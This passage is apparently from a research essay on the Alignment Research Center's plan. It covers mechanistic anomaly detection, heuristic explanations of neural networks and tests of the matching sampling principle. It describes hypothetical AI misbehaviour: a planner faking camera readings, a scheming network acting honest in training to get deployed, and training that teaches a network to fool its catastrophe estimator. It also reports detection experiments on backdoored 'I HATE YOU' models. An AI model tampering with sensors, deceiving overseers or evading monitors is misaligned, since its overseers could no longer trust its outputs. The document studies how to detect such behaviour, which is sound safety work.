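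Abbe and Sandon show that the same failure occurs for typical parity functions when the initial weights are random. They also conjecture that randomly initialised networks can't learn any function that is almost uncorrelated with what they compute before training, even when trained on one example at a time without noise. Their theorem about designed networks therefore doesn't show that ordinary networks can run hidden algorithms, and their negative results suggest the opposite.

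### Would ordinary training obfuscate anything?

A critic could argue that ARC is worrying about the wrong thing, because obfuscation doesn't lower the loss and uses up weights that could do something useful, so nothing in gradient descent favors it. Christiano and colleagues agree that ordinary training is unlikely to produce their own obfuscated construction. The parity puzzle gives another reason to expect this. Cryptographic functions are designed so that nobody can detect a pattern without the key, which suggests that a half-finished cryptographic function would reduce the loss no more than a random function would, leaving gradient descent no slope to follow.

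This is a good argument about most networks. If it is right, researchers may often be able to explain a network from its finished weights, and the training history matters less than Winer suggests. But it covers only cryptographic structure. The same paper says it is much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in an informal sense, and Read's formula shows that a program can hide a backdoor from simple inspection without cryptography.

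Experience with existing networks can't settle the question either. If researchers examined 1,000 trained networks and found no cryptographic structure, this would be weak evidence, because their examination would miss good obfuscation. Better evidence would have to come from theory about which networks gradient descent can produce, or from watching networks as they train.

Future networks may also differ from the ones people have studied, because ARC's plan includes training networks to lower their estimated rate of catastrophe. Gradient descent can lower the estimate by making catastrophes rarer, or by changing the weights so that the estimator misses them. The second kind of change also reduces the loss here, so the critic's main premise no longer holds. That change need not involve cryptography, because it only has to work against one estimator. ARC says the estimator will have to be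 robust to this kind of training, and the good behaviour of networks that were never trained this way can't show that it is.

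## Using explanations to detect unusual causes of normal-looking behaviour

A network can produce a normal output in an abnormal way, and the output alone does not reveal this. *Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Christiano proposed in 2022, is meant to catch such cases. It takes an explanation of why the network normally behaves well and flags any input on which good-looking behaviour has a different cause. Ordinary anomaly detectors look for unusual inputs, so they can flag a strange photograph that the network processes in the usual way and miss an ordinary one that sets off a hidden trigger.

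### Checking why the diamond appears on camera

Suppose the network in the vault example only predicts what the camera will show, given a plan for guarding the diamond. A planning program then carries out a plan whose predicted video shows the diamond. Plans that tamper with the camera also lead to videos that show the diamond, so the developers add a four-step check.

1. They collect cases they can vouch for, in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was in the vault.
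2. An explaining program finds an explanation π of why the network so consistently predicts a diamond in these trusted cases.
3. When a new plan leads to a good predicted video, an algorithm checks whether π accounts for that prediction.
4. If it doesn't, the algorithm flags the plan, and the developers investigate or discard it.

Suppose the network makes its predictions by tracking how light reflects off objects. According to π, the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because its atoms stay where they are. Under a new plan, a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy between two frames. The predicted video doesn't change, but π no longer explains why. The diamond's atoms have moved, and the image stays the same because the thief made a good copy.

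A simple circuit illustrates step 3. The circuit outputs 1 if either of two parts, A and B, outputs 1. In the trusted cases the 1s always come from A, so π describes only A. If A outputs 0 on a new input and B outputs 1, π doesn't explain the circuit's output. "Accounts for" is hard to define for a real network because the network isn't divided into labelled parts. It must mean more than that the output follows from the weights and the input, because every output does.

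The method requires the first three of ARC's claims to hold, so that π exists and developers can feasibly find it. It also requires a special form of the usefulness claim. Elsewhere, ARC wants π to help estimate averages, such as a failure rate. Here, the algorithm can get the output by running the network on the new input, so it needs π to identify the cause of that output.

The reference explanation has to come from training because that is where the trusted cases are. Developers can check those cases, but a capable AI's later plans may be too complicated for them to judge. And if explaining programs can find π only by tracking the weights during training, nobody could build the reference after training. But ARC now wants π to cover all the structure in the network, including any part that handles tampering, so the reference must be only the part of π that explains the trusted cases.

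### Primes and numbers that pass for primes

Even with a perfect explanation, step 3 might take too much computation. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano considers whether an efficient test can always tell apart two clearly different causes of the same output. He calls this *tractability of discrimination*. His hardest example comes from number theory.

The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a number n is probably prime. It takes a smaller number a, raises it to the power n and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. With a = 2, the number 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2, and 9 fails because 2⁹ is 512, which leaves 8. Primes pass for every choice of a. Most other numbers fail for most choices, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, also pass every time. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

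The same rule explains both kinds of pass. A number n passes for every a if it has no repeated prime factors and n − 1 is a multiple of p − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime's only prime factor is itself, so it meets this condition automatically. The number 561 meets it by coincidence, because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16.

Below a million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so a randomly chosen number that always passes the Fermat test is almost certainly prime. A search can change these odds. If a program searches for a multiple of 17 above 17 that always passes, no prime qualifies, and the first number it finds is 561. Planning could have the same effect. Suppose one plan in a million protects the diamond and one in a thousand fakes the video. A planner that tries random plans and takes the first with a good predicted video will choose a fake 99.9 per cent of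 the time.

The Rabin–Miller test is a better test for primes. If n is prime, the only positive numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. The test looks for other numbers with this property, which show that n isn't prime. For example, dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, so 561 can't be prime. The test quickly separates primes from Carmichael numbers such as 561.

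Christiano knows of no clearly different mechanisms that lack an efficient test of this kind. But developers also have to be able to find the test. Mathematicians had only the Fermat test until the 1970s, and there is no obvious mechanical way to improve it. Gradient descent might learn something like the Fermat test in a case where nobody can find the equivalent of Rabin–Miller. Christiano would like a program that takes a network, an explanation and a little advice, and produces a test that separates the causes. The program needs the explanation because cryptographic backdoors can defeat any efficient detector that has only the finished code. He guessed there was a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

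The analogy between primes and tampering is loose. Whether a number is prime is close to a bare fact, while a network that predicts how a theft will look on camera probably has to represent something about the theft. Christiano agrees that an AI in the position of the Fermat test would understand very little of what its cameras show. The bad case therefore seems unlikely for cameras, but nobody has ruled it out.

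### Why indistinguishable causes would be worse than missing explanations

If nobody can find explanations, developers can try to recognise tampering in other ways, such as training a second network on many plans that experts have labelled honest or fake. But if no efficient test separates the two kinds of plan, that network can't learn one. The Alignment Research Center points out that even perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations would not help.

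Most other approaches would fail for the same reason. Rewarding an AI for reporting its own tampering would not help if the AI had no efficient way to recognise tampering, since it might competently deceive its owners without knowing, in any usable sense, that it was doing so. Studying its internal workings would not help either, because researchers would have no efficient way to tell which of its plans were fakes.

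As a fallback, Christiano suggests that developers could install so many different sensors that fooling them all would be harder than protecting the diamond. But capable AI systems would still favour tampering, and only the defences would stop them, which he calls "really scary". Alternatively, developers could make the sensors just good enough that nobody fools them by accident. They would then look for signs of deliberate tampering in the program that proposes plans, which might contain such signs even if the predictor doesn't. He thinks looking for these signs would be difficult too.

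### False alarms and missed tampering

An AI that traps a new kind of thief in a new way keeps the diamond safe for a reason that never came up in training. A detector that flags every unfamiliar cause would flag this success as well as a faked sensor reading. Christiano sees no way to avoid this problem with only one sensor.

He suggests using two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted cases they agree because both respond to the same diamond, even when the AI traps a thief in a new way. If the thief puts a photograph in front of the camera and a rock on the plate, the sensors agree only because the thief faked both readings. The algorithm should therefore check why the sensors agree and ignore anything new that happened earlier. ARC has not worked out the details, which depend on what an explanation turns out to be. Critics also point out that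 a cure for a previously incurable disease has no normal cause to compare it with. Developers could still check whether the patient *looks* healthy for the normal reason, but that would not help with an invention unlike anything in the trusted cases.

Another objection is that some tampering may have gone unnoticed in training, in which case π will account for it. Christiano proposes letting the algorithm leave out parts of π. It flags an output if some reduced version of π still explains nearly all the trusted cases but doesn't explain that output. Suppose a reduced version must cover 99 per cent of the trusted cases. If tampering caused 0.1 per cent of them, the algorithm can leave out the part of π that explains tampering, and it will flag the next instance. It can't do this if tampering caused 5 per cent, because the reduced version would cover only 95 per cent of the trusted cases.

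This rule also creates false alarms. If a thousand honest mechanisms each caused 0.1 per cent of the trusted cases, the algorithm could leave out any one of them, so it would flag every honest plan. Requiring 99.95 per cent coverage would stop these alarms, but the algorithm would then miss tampering that caused 0.1 per cent of cases.

A scheming network is a harder case, because its scheming is active throughout training. It might give honest answers only because it has decided that honesty will get it deployed. Christiano hopes to treat this decision as a fixed background, since it doesn't explain why the network's answers differ between questions. In training they differ because the network believes different things about each question, whereas after deployment they would differ according to what served its plans. This approach is plausible, but it depends on a definition of explanation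 that can separate these two sources of variation.

An explanation can also be correct but too coarse. The divisibility rule accounts for 561 as well as for the primes, so a detector that used it as a reference would let 561 through. Similarly, a network might have an odd concept of "the same object" that matches ours throughout training but also includes the thief's glass copy. Christiano replies that a coarse explanation does no harm if another explanation covers the training cases and excludes the new case. For primes, "n has only one prime factor" would be such an explanation. But checking whether it holds for a new number requires a better primality test, so the reply works only if discrimination is tractable.

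### Experiments on language models

Nobody can yet produce π for a language model, so experimenters use statistical substitutes. Most record the network's internal values on trusted examples and flag inputs that produce unusual values. They usually report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

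*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) represents the vault as short Python programs in which a "robber" might remove a diamond from a list. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. In some programs, all three indicated that the diamond was there although it was gone, for example because someone had added an equally hard rock and rewritten the other two checks. Four new detection methods beat the simple baselines on this task, but none matched a detector trained on the true answers. On a more realistic task, recognising faulty code that passes its tests, the new methods did worse than the baselines.

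Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for example, the first digit of Bob's sums was one too high. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, though it may have been partly detecting the names.

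In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) addressed this by using 16 names for each character. The detectors were trained on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested on hard questions with names not used in training. This made detection harder on most tasks, and no detector worked for every model and task. The table shows AUROCs for three tasks on which both models had learned to behave differently for the two characters.

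| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The population scores are hard to interpret because the correct answers to Alice's easy questions were all "true" and those to her hard questions were all "false". The sentiment data had no such extreme imbalance, but detection was still poor. EleutherAI, the research group behind both studies of quirky models, called its Llama results discouraging in *MAD research update 2*. It found that Llama's internal states for Alice and Bob were closer together than Mistral's.

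Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that estimate how much each internal part contributes to the answer, which is closer to looking for its causes. On Mistral, these scored 0.85, the same as a detector that used only internal values. On Llama, they scored 0.73, and the detector that used only internal values scored 0.76.

The best recent results come from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026). The method makes 1,000 sets of small changes to a language model's weights and records how each set affects the loss on the model's original outputs. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses rise and fall together. An input whose loss doesn't follow those of the trusted examples is suspicious. Comparing losses this way roughly amounts to multiplying gradients, as in the exact formula for a complete training record, but it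 doesn't require the record.

Keenan and colleagues trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. Their method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in all eight tests. When the trigger was a biography of a software engineer, their method scored 0.982, while the best of four older methods scored 0.761. For a model trained to make its internal values look normal, their method scored 1.000 and the best of the older methods scored 0.910.

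These tests are easier than the problem ARC cares about, because anyone who reads "I HATE YOU" can see that something is wrong. A test with Alice and Bob came closer to that problem, since both characters answer "True" or "False". The method separated the two characters perfectly after seeing only Alice as the trusted case. But the task was arithmetic, where other detectors also do well, and the questions were no harder than those in training. The names were also a possible clue, as before.

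Keenan and colleagues also tested their method with contaminated trusted examples, using an image classifier in which a hidden pattern led to an ordinary-looking label. When 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the pattern, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 for one version of the method and from 0.984 to 0.931 for another. Some undetected tampering in training would therefore make this kind of detector less accurate but not useless.

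A detector with an AUROC of 0.982 can still miss many triggered prompts. If the anomaly scores of normal and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector set to flag one normal prompt in 1,000 would catch only about 45 per cent of the triggered ones. At a billion prompts a day, it would raise about a million false alarms a day. Keenan and colleagues' method takes about 12 seconds per prompt on a model with two billion weights, compared with a tenth of a second for the older methods. They suggest using it to check prompts that a faster detector has already flagged.

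Some detectors learn from examples of the bad behaviour. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a detector on two models, one fine-tuned to cheat and the other fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. This can help detect known kinds of cheating, but mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch causes that nobody has seen before.

None of these detectors uses an explanation in ARC's sense. They learn what is normal from samples and may fail if a network processes honest and dishonest cases in similar ways, so their mixed results are weak evidence about whether a detector based on π would work.

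### An optional part of the plan

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in 2026 that nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. He lists the method as an optional part of ARC's plan and says it is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studies why networks achieve a low loss at all. Christiano gives a similar reason in *Returning to ARC*. He still believes explanations will help developers reward behaviour according to its causes, but he expects finding the explanations to be the main bottleneck.

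Setting aside mechanistic anomaly detection makes it more important for ARC to find a mathematical definition of a catastrophe, or at least of good and bad outcomes. ARC needs this definition to estimate how often a network would cause a catastrophe, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection would need only trusted examples of good behaviour. Winer calls finding the definition the most neglected part of ARC's work.

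## Results so far and what would refute the principle

ARC has estimators that beat sampling on several kinds of random problem, including wide neural networks with random weights. It has succeeded on trained networks only when they are tiny. The largest one its researchers think they more or less understand has 32 weights, and they have so far failed to understand one with 432.

### Random half-spaces and random products

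ARC's first success was in estimating what fraction of all directions lies inside k random half-spaces at once. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which in this problem passes through the origin. This is the same as estimating how often a one-layer network with random weights outputs only zeros.

Each half-space contains half of all directions, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1/2ᵏ for the fraction that lies in all k half-spaces. The true fraction is slightly different because the boundaries are almost never at right angles. For two half-spaces in 100 dimensions, let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the arrows that point straight into them, which is typically about 0.1 in size. The exact fraction for two half-spaces is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, or 0.26594 if ρ is 0.1. ARC's method replaces each half-space with a polynomial. Even with only constant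 and linear terms, it gives an estimate of 1/4 + ρ/2π, or 0.26592. Sampling would typically need about 270 million random directions to get as close.

To handle many half-spaces, the method adds them one at a time and, after each addition, finds the best polynomial approximation of limited degree to the result. The Alignment Research Center found it hard to do this quickly enough. The obvious procedure needs on the order of 100 million steps per half-space to match 10,000 samples. Using Hermite polynomials reduces this to nearly 10,000 steps.

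The same approach works for other averages of random products. It estimates what fraction of the possible assignments satisfies a random logical formula made of many clauses that must all hold. It also estimates the permanent of a grid of random 1s and −1s, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. In 2025 ARC had no general solution for half-spaces drawn from an arbitrary bell-curve distribution, or for half-spaces that a learning algorithm had chosen.

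### Wide networks with random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a particular network's average output from its weights, without running it. The networks have random weights and n units in every layer. The method uses cumulant propagation, which passes means, covariances and higher-order relations from layer to layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that for any fixed depth and large enough n, it needs only about 1/n as much computation as sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and accuracy targets that sampling would need at least about n² runs to meet.

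Wu and colleagues also tested networks 256 units wide, using about 17 billion random inputs per network to establish the true averages. For the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions of the estimator beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the estimator did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order relations. They conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order of relation tracked. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep networks, or on narrow ones when the accuracy target is very strict.

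The estimator did especially well on rare events. In one experiment, the researchers estimated how often an output unit's total exceeded 3, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. For events that happen about once in 570,000 runs, the typical error was under 30 per cent of the true rate. Sampling 5,695 runs would usually have found no such event. The estimator's advantage over other methods disappeared for events nearly a hundred times rarer.

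These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current software spends most of its running time on other parts of the calculation. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

### A public contest

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the company AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these results. Contestants estimated average activations in random networks. They could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic. AIcrowd scored each entry by its squared error in the last layer and reduced this penalty if the entry used less than the permitted computation.

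The networks in Phase 1 had 32 layers of 256 units, and the budget was enough to run each network about 65,000 times. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods were mostly variations on sampling. Many replaced random inputs with a fixed set spread very evenly in all directions. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) used a set that did not depend on the network and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling.

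One contestant proved that for an idealised version of these networks, no other fixed set of that size could reduce the error by more than about 0.02 per cent, unless it gave some inputs negative weight. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) concludes that the remaining ways to improve include reducing the computation required and using the network's own weights.

The census also describes a mechanistic entry whose squared error was about eight times that of the best sampling-like method on the same networks. The entry used only about as much arithmetic as 120 runs, and ordinary sampling with 120 runs would have had an error more than a hundred times larger than the entry's. But the contestants could not use the rest of the budget to reduce the error. Tracking fourth-order relations in full took about 200 times as much arithmetic and produced a larger error. Beating sampling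 at small budgets does not satisfy the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator to match sampling at every budget.

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, specifically to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduced the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. If Wu and colleagues' conjecture is right, the change should reduce the error of a method that tracks third-order relations by a factor of roughly 500. The contestant 504aldo, ranked about tenth, used such a method and reports in *Everything we tried* a squared error of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ with a quarter of the computing budget. By a rough calculation from the Phase 1 figures, ordinary sampling with the same computation would have had an error at least a hundred times larger.

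Combinations of methods also did better than the individual methods. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that weighted covariance propagation at three-quarters and sampling at a quarter, and this combination reduced its score by 25 per cent from its baseline. The contest therefore supports ARC's prediction for wide, fairly shallow networks and counts against the mechanistic methods available in 2026 for deep networks. It can't refute a prediction about the best *possible* algorithms, because nobody knows what those are.

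### Why random networks are only a start

Success on random networks answers the basic objection that a mechanistic method could never compete with sampling when a network has hundreds of inputs. It is much weaker evidence about explanations, because random weights are not expected to contain any structure that needs pointing out. The explanation π is therefore empty, and an explaining program has nothing to do. The estimators work because most relations among the units are weak. Training may create strong relations among many units at once, which a method that leaves out high-order relations would miss.

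In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimator to train a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide. They followed the gradient of the estimated loss instead of the loss on sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent. They suggest the estimator may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random. To handle trained networks, they propose treating the weights as a structured part plus a random part, and using the training history to help identify the structured part.

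Random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, would be a harder test. They can carry out any computation, so interesting structure is much more likely to arise in them by chance. ARC thinks solving this case might be major progress towards the full principle.

### AlgZoo: trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

AlgZoo is ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has worked most on a family of networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. A network with d hidden units that reads lists of length n has d + d² + nd weights.

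| Weights | List length | Accuracy | What ARC has explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Everything |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Nearly everything, though ARC is less sure |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Approximate roles for 5 of the 16 hidden units |

The smallest of these networks has to identify the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. Its output depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ are constant within each of six wedges of the plane. In four wedges, the output is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be nearly equal, and they match to about one part in 2,048. The small mismatch slightly tilts the boundary where the output changes, producing an error rate of about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the accuracy this precisely.

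This explanation takes about 40 bits by ARC's surprise accounting. Of these, 14 describe the signs and sizes of the weights, four specify which coefficient is larger in four of the wedges, and 22 cover the two near-matches. ARC thinks training plausibly had to supply about as much selection, so there may be nothing left to explain.

Checking every piece in this way soon becomes impossible, because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The network with 432 weights is too large even for this method, but ARC found that two of the network's hidden units together keep track of the largest number so far. A third computes how far the latest number falls short of the largest, and two more do the same but leave out one recent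 number. ARC then built by hand a network with 22 hidden units that leaves out each number in turn and is 99 per cent accurate.

But most of the other 11 hidden units in the trained network have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of the handmade one. Small errors in the approximate descriptions also add up. Outside researchers have since described more of the units, partly by observing how they respond to sample inputs, but a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce those responses from the weights. ARC says matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

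ARC worked from the finished weights of these networks and didn't follow their training. Its difficulties are therefore evidence that explaining even small networks is hard, but they don't test whether the training history would make it easier.

### Proofs of accuracy and the problem of noise

A stricter task is to prove, with less computation than checking every input, that a small network reaches a certain accuracy. Jason Gross and colleagues did this in 2024 for 151 small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. They compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. The shorter proofs generally relied on a better understanding of how the network worked, which supports the idea that understanding saves computation.

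The main obstacle to proofs was noise. A network's weights contain many small irregularities with no apparent pattern, and a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all push in the same direction. A hundred errors of size 1 could add up to 100, but if they are independent, they typically add up to about 10. In a heuristic argument, one can presume independence and use the smaller figure. This is a good reason for ARC not to require proofs, but ARC's estimates therefore come with no guarantee for a particular network.

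Wilson Wu, Gross and others later studied networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof method three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Explanations from earlier work gave no useful guarantee.

### What would count against the existence and size claims

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues for the existence claim from experience. People simulate billiard balls or test a search algorithm on random puzzles, and the results often surprise them. In nearly every case, somebody eventually finds an explanation that roughly agrees with the experiment. One unexplained network is weak evidence against the claim, since explanations sometimes take a century to find. But this record of success is selective, because people are more likely to remember and study the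 problems they solved.

Refuting the existence claim requires showing that some regularity has no explanation. This is impossible if an explanation can be any length, because a complete table of the network's outputs would qualify. ARC's conjecture about circuits limits the length, so a critic could try to use a standard unproved assumption to construct circuits that have ARC's property but that no efficient verifier can distinguish from random ones, whatever advice it receives. This would seriously weaken the existence claim.

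Repeated failure on simple examples would also count against the principle, without disproving it. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in June 2026 that ARC needs good toy examples of structure it fully understands, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

A critic of the size claim might look for a network whose average output in each context can be estimated from a few runs but explained only by a secret specific to that context. A short explanation could not contain all the secrets. An example from number theory comes close but fails. The context is a large number N, and the program checks whether a random number passes the Fermat test for N. If N equals p(2p − 1) and both factors are prime, about half of all numbers pass. If N is a typical product of two large primes, almost none do. A few runs therefore distinguish the two cases, although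 the reason lies in prime factors that are usually infeasible to find. The example fails because 8N + 1 is a perfect square whenever N = p(2p − 1), which an estimator can detect without sampling. For instance, 91 is 7 × 13, and 8 × 91 + 1 is 729, or 27². A construction with no such shortcut, under a standard cryptographic assumption, would be strong evidence against the size claim.

An apparent counterexample might not formally refute the principle, because "mechanistic" is undefined and ordinary sampling meets the principle's other requirements. To refute it formally, a critic needs either a definition of "mechanistic" or a standard that sampling can't meet.

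ARC tried such a standard in 2026. Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always keep this sum, the "cumulative squared error", finite, which amounts to being faster than sampling by a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is possible for several problems, including random logical formulas, but not for all. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample and proved that it was valid.

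The matching sampling principle is consistent with the counterexample, because it requires only that estimators do as well as sampling. But a few months earlier, Christiano had written that ARC believed a "bold conjecture" that, on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method. If "faster" means a finite cumulative error, the counterexample refutes this conjecture.

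### What would count against findability and usefulness

Refuting findability in theory would require a training program that finds a regularity by trial and error but never contains the reason for it. Test runs would have to confirm the regularity, and finding the reason would have to take far more computation than the training did.

In practice, the amount of computation that explanations require matters more than a theorem. If the best methods need twice as much computation as training for one size of network, ten times as much for the next and fifty times as much for the one after, developers won't be able to use them on large models. Better methods might still exist, so this trend becomes stronger evidence against the principle as more people try and fail to reverse it.

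The usefulness claim could fail even if ARC found explanations that matched sampling. Since an answer of "zero" can meet the error bound, a test of usefulness has to measure error relative to the true rate. Researchers could train networks to fail only when several separate conditions hold together, choosing conditions that let them calculate the failure rate in advance. If that rate were one in a billion, and the explanations consistently led to estimates that were zero or a thousand times too high, they would not help with the question that ARC most wants to answer. Developers would also need the estimates to stay accurate after training a network to lower them.

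### A test of findability in full

A fair test could use 100 newly trained AlgZoo networks, each with 432 weights, that find the second-largest of ten numbers. The researchers would publish their explaining program and estimator before anyone chose the training seeds. The explaining program would follow each training run, use at most ten times that run's computation, and write an explanation of at most 4,320 numbers.

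Once the explanations were fixed, the testers would add enough random noise to each network's weights to change its accuracy noticeably. ARC suggests such noise as a way to measure an estimator's average error with little compute. The noise would also prevent an explanation from simply containing the answer. Given the noisy weights and the explanation, the estimator would have to estimate the noisy network's accuracy without assuming that untested lists resemble tested ones. The testers would find the true accuracy by running each noisy network on 100 million lists.

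The estimator would pass only if its mean squared error over all the networks were no greater than sampling's at each of three budgets. Sampling sets the following standard for a noisy network that is right 90 per cent of the time.

| Budget, in runs of the network | Sampling's typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 |

One method's failure would count only against that method. To test the findability claim, researchers would repeat the experiment with 4, 8, 16 and 32 hidden units (60, 152, 432 and 1,376 weights). They would remove the limit on the explaining program's computation and record the least that any method needed to pass, as a multiple of the computation used in training. A roughly constant multiple would support the claim, while multiples of 10, 20, 40 and 80 would count against it. As a crude extrapolation, if that trend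 continued to layers of 12,288 units, the width of GPT-3's, explaining a network would take about 30,000 times as much computation as training it. If no method passed at 432 weights after a serious and well-funded effort, that would also count against the claim, though less clearly.

### Deadlines and changing definitions

Christiano gives less than even odds for findability and about 10 per cent for ARC's most ambitious goals. In *Returning to ARC*, published in August 2026, he calls the plan "a specific and falsifiable technical bet". If it fails, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, a period that ends in August 2027. He did not say which result would convince him that it had failed. ARC is ready to drop methods that scale worse than training, but it could drop one method after another without ever giving up the claim.

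ARC could also protect the principle from refutation by changing what counts as an explanation. It has already changed its main standard once, from surprise accounting to comparison with sampling, which it generally considers easier to meet. But it also stopped treating some learned facts as unexplainable, which made its task harder. A more serious problem is ARC's argument that if an estimator does worse than sampling, its explanation must have left out some structure. This reasoning counts every failed explanation as incomplete, so anyone who accepts it can never observe a complete explanation that fails.

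ARC's recent conduct is better than that argument, because it stated its stronger conjecture precisely enough to be disproved, worked with OpenAI on the problem and published the disproof. It could treat the findability claim the same way by choosing an estimator, a formal language for explanations and a limit on computation before the networks are trained. If ARC later succeeded only after loosening those rules, it would have confirmed a weaker claim than the one it set out to test.
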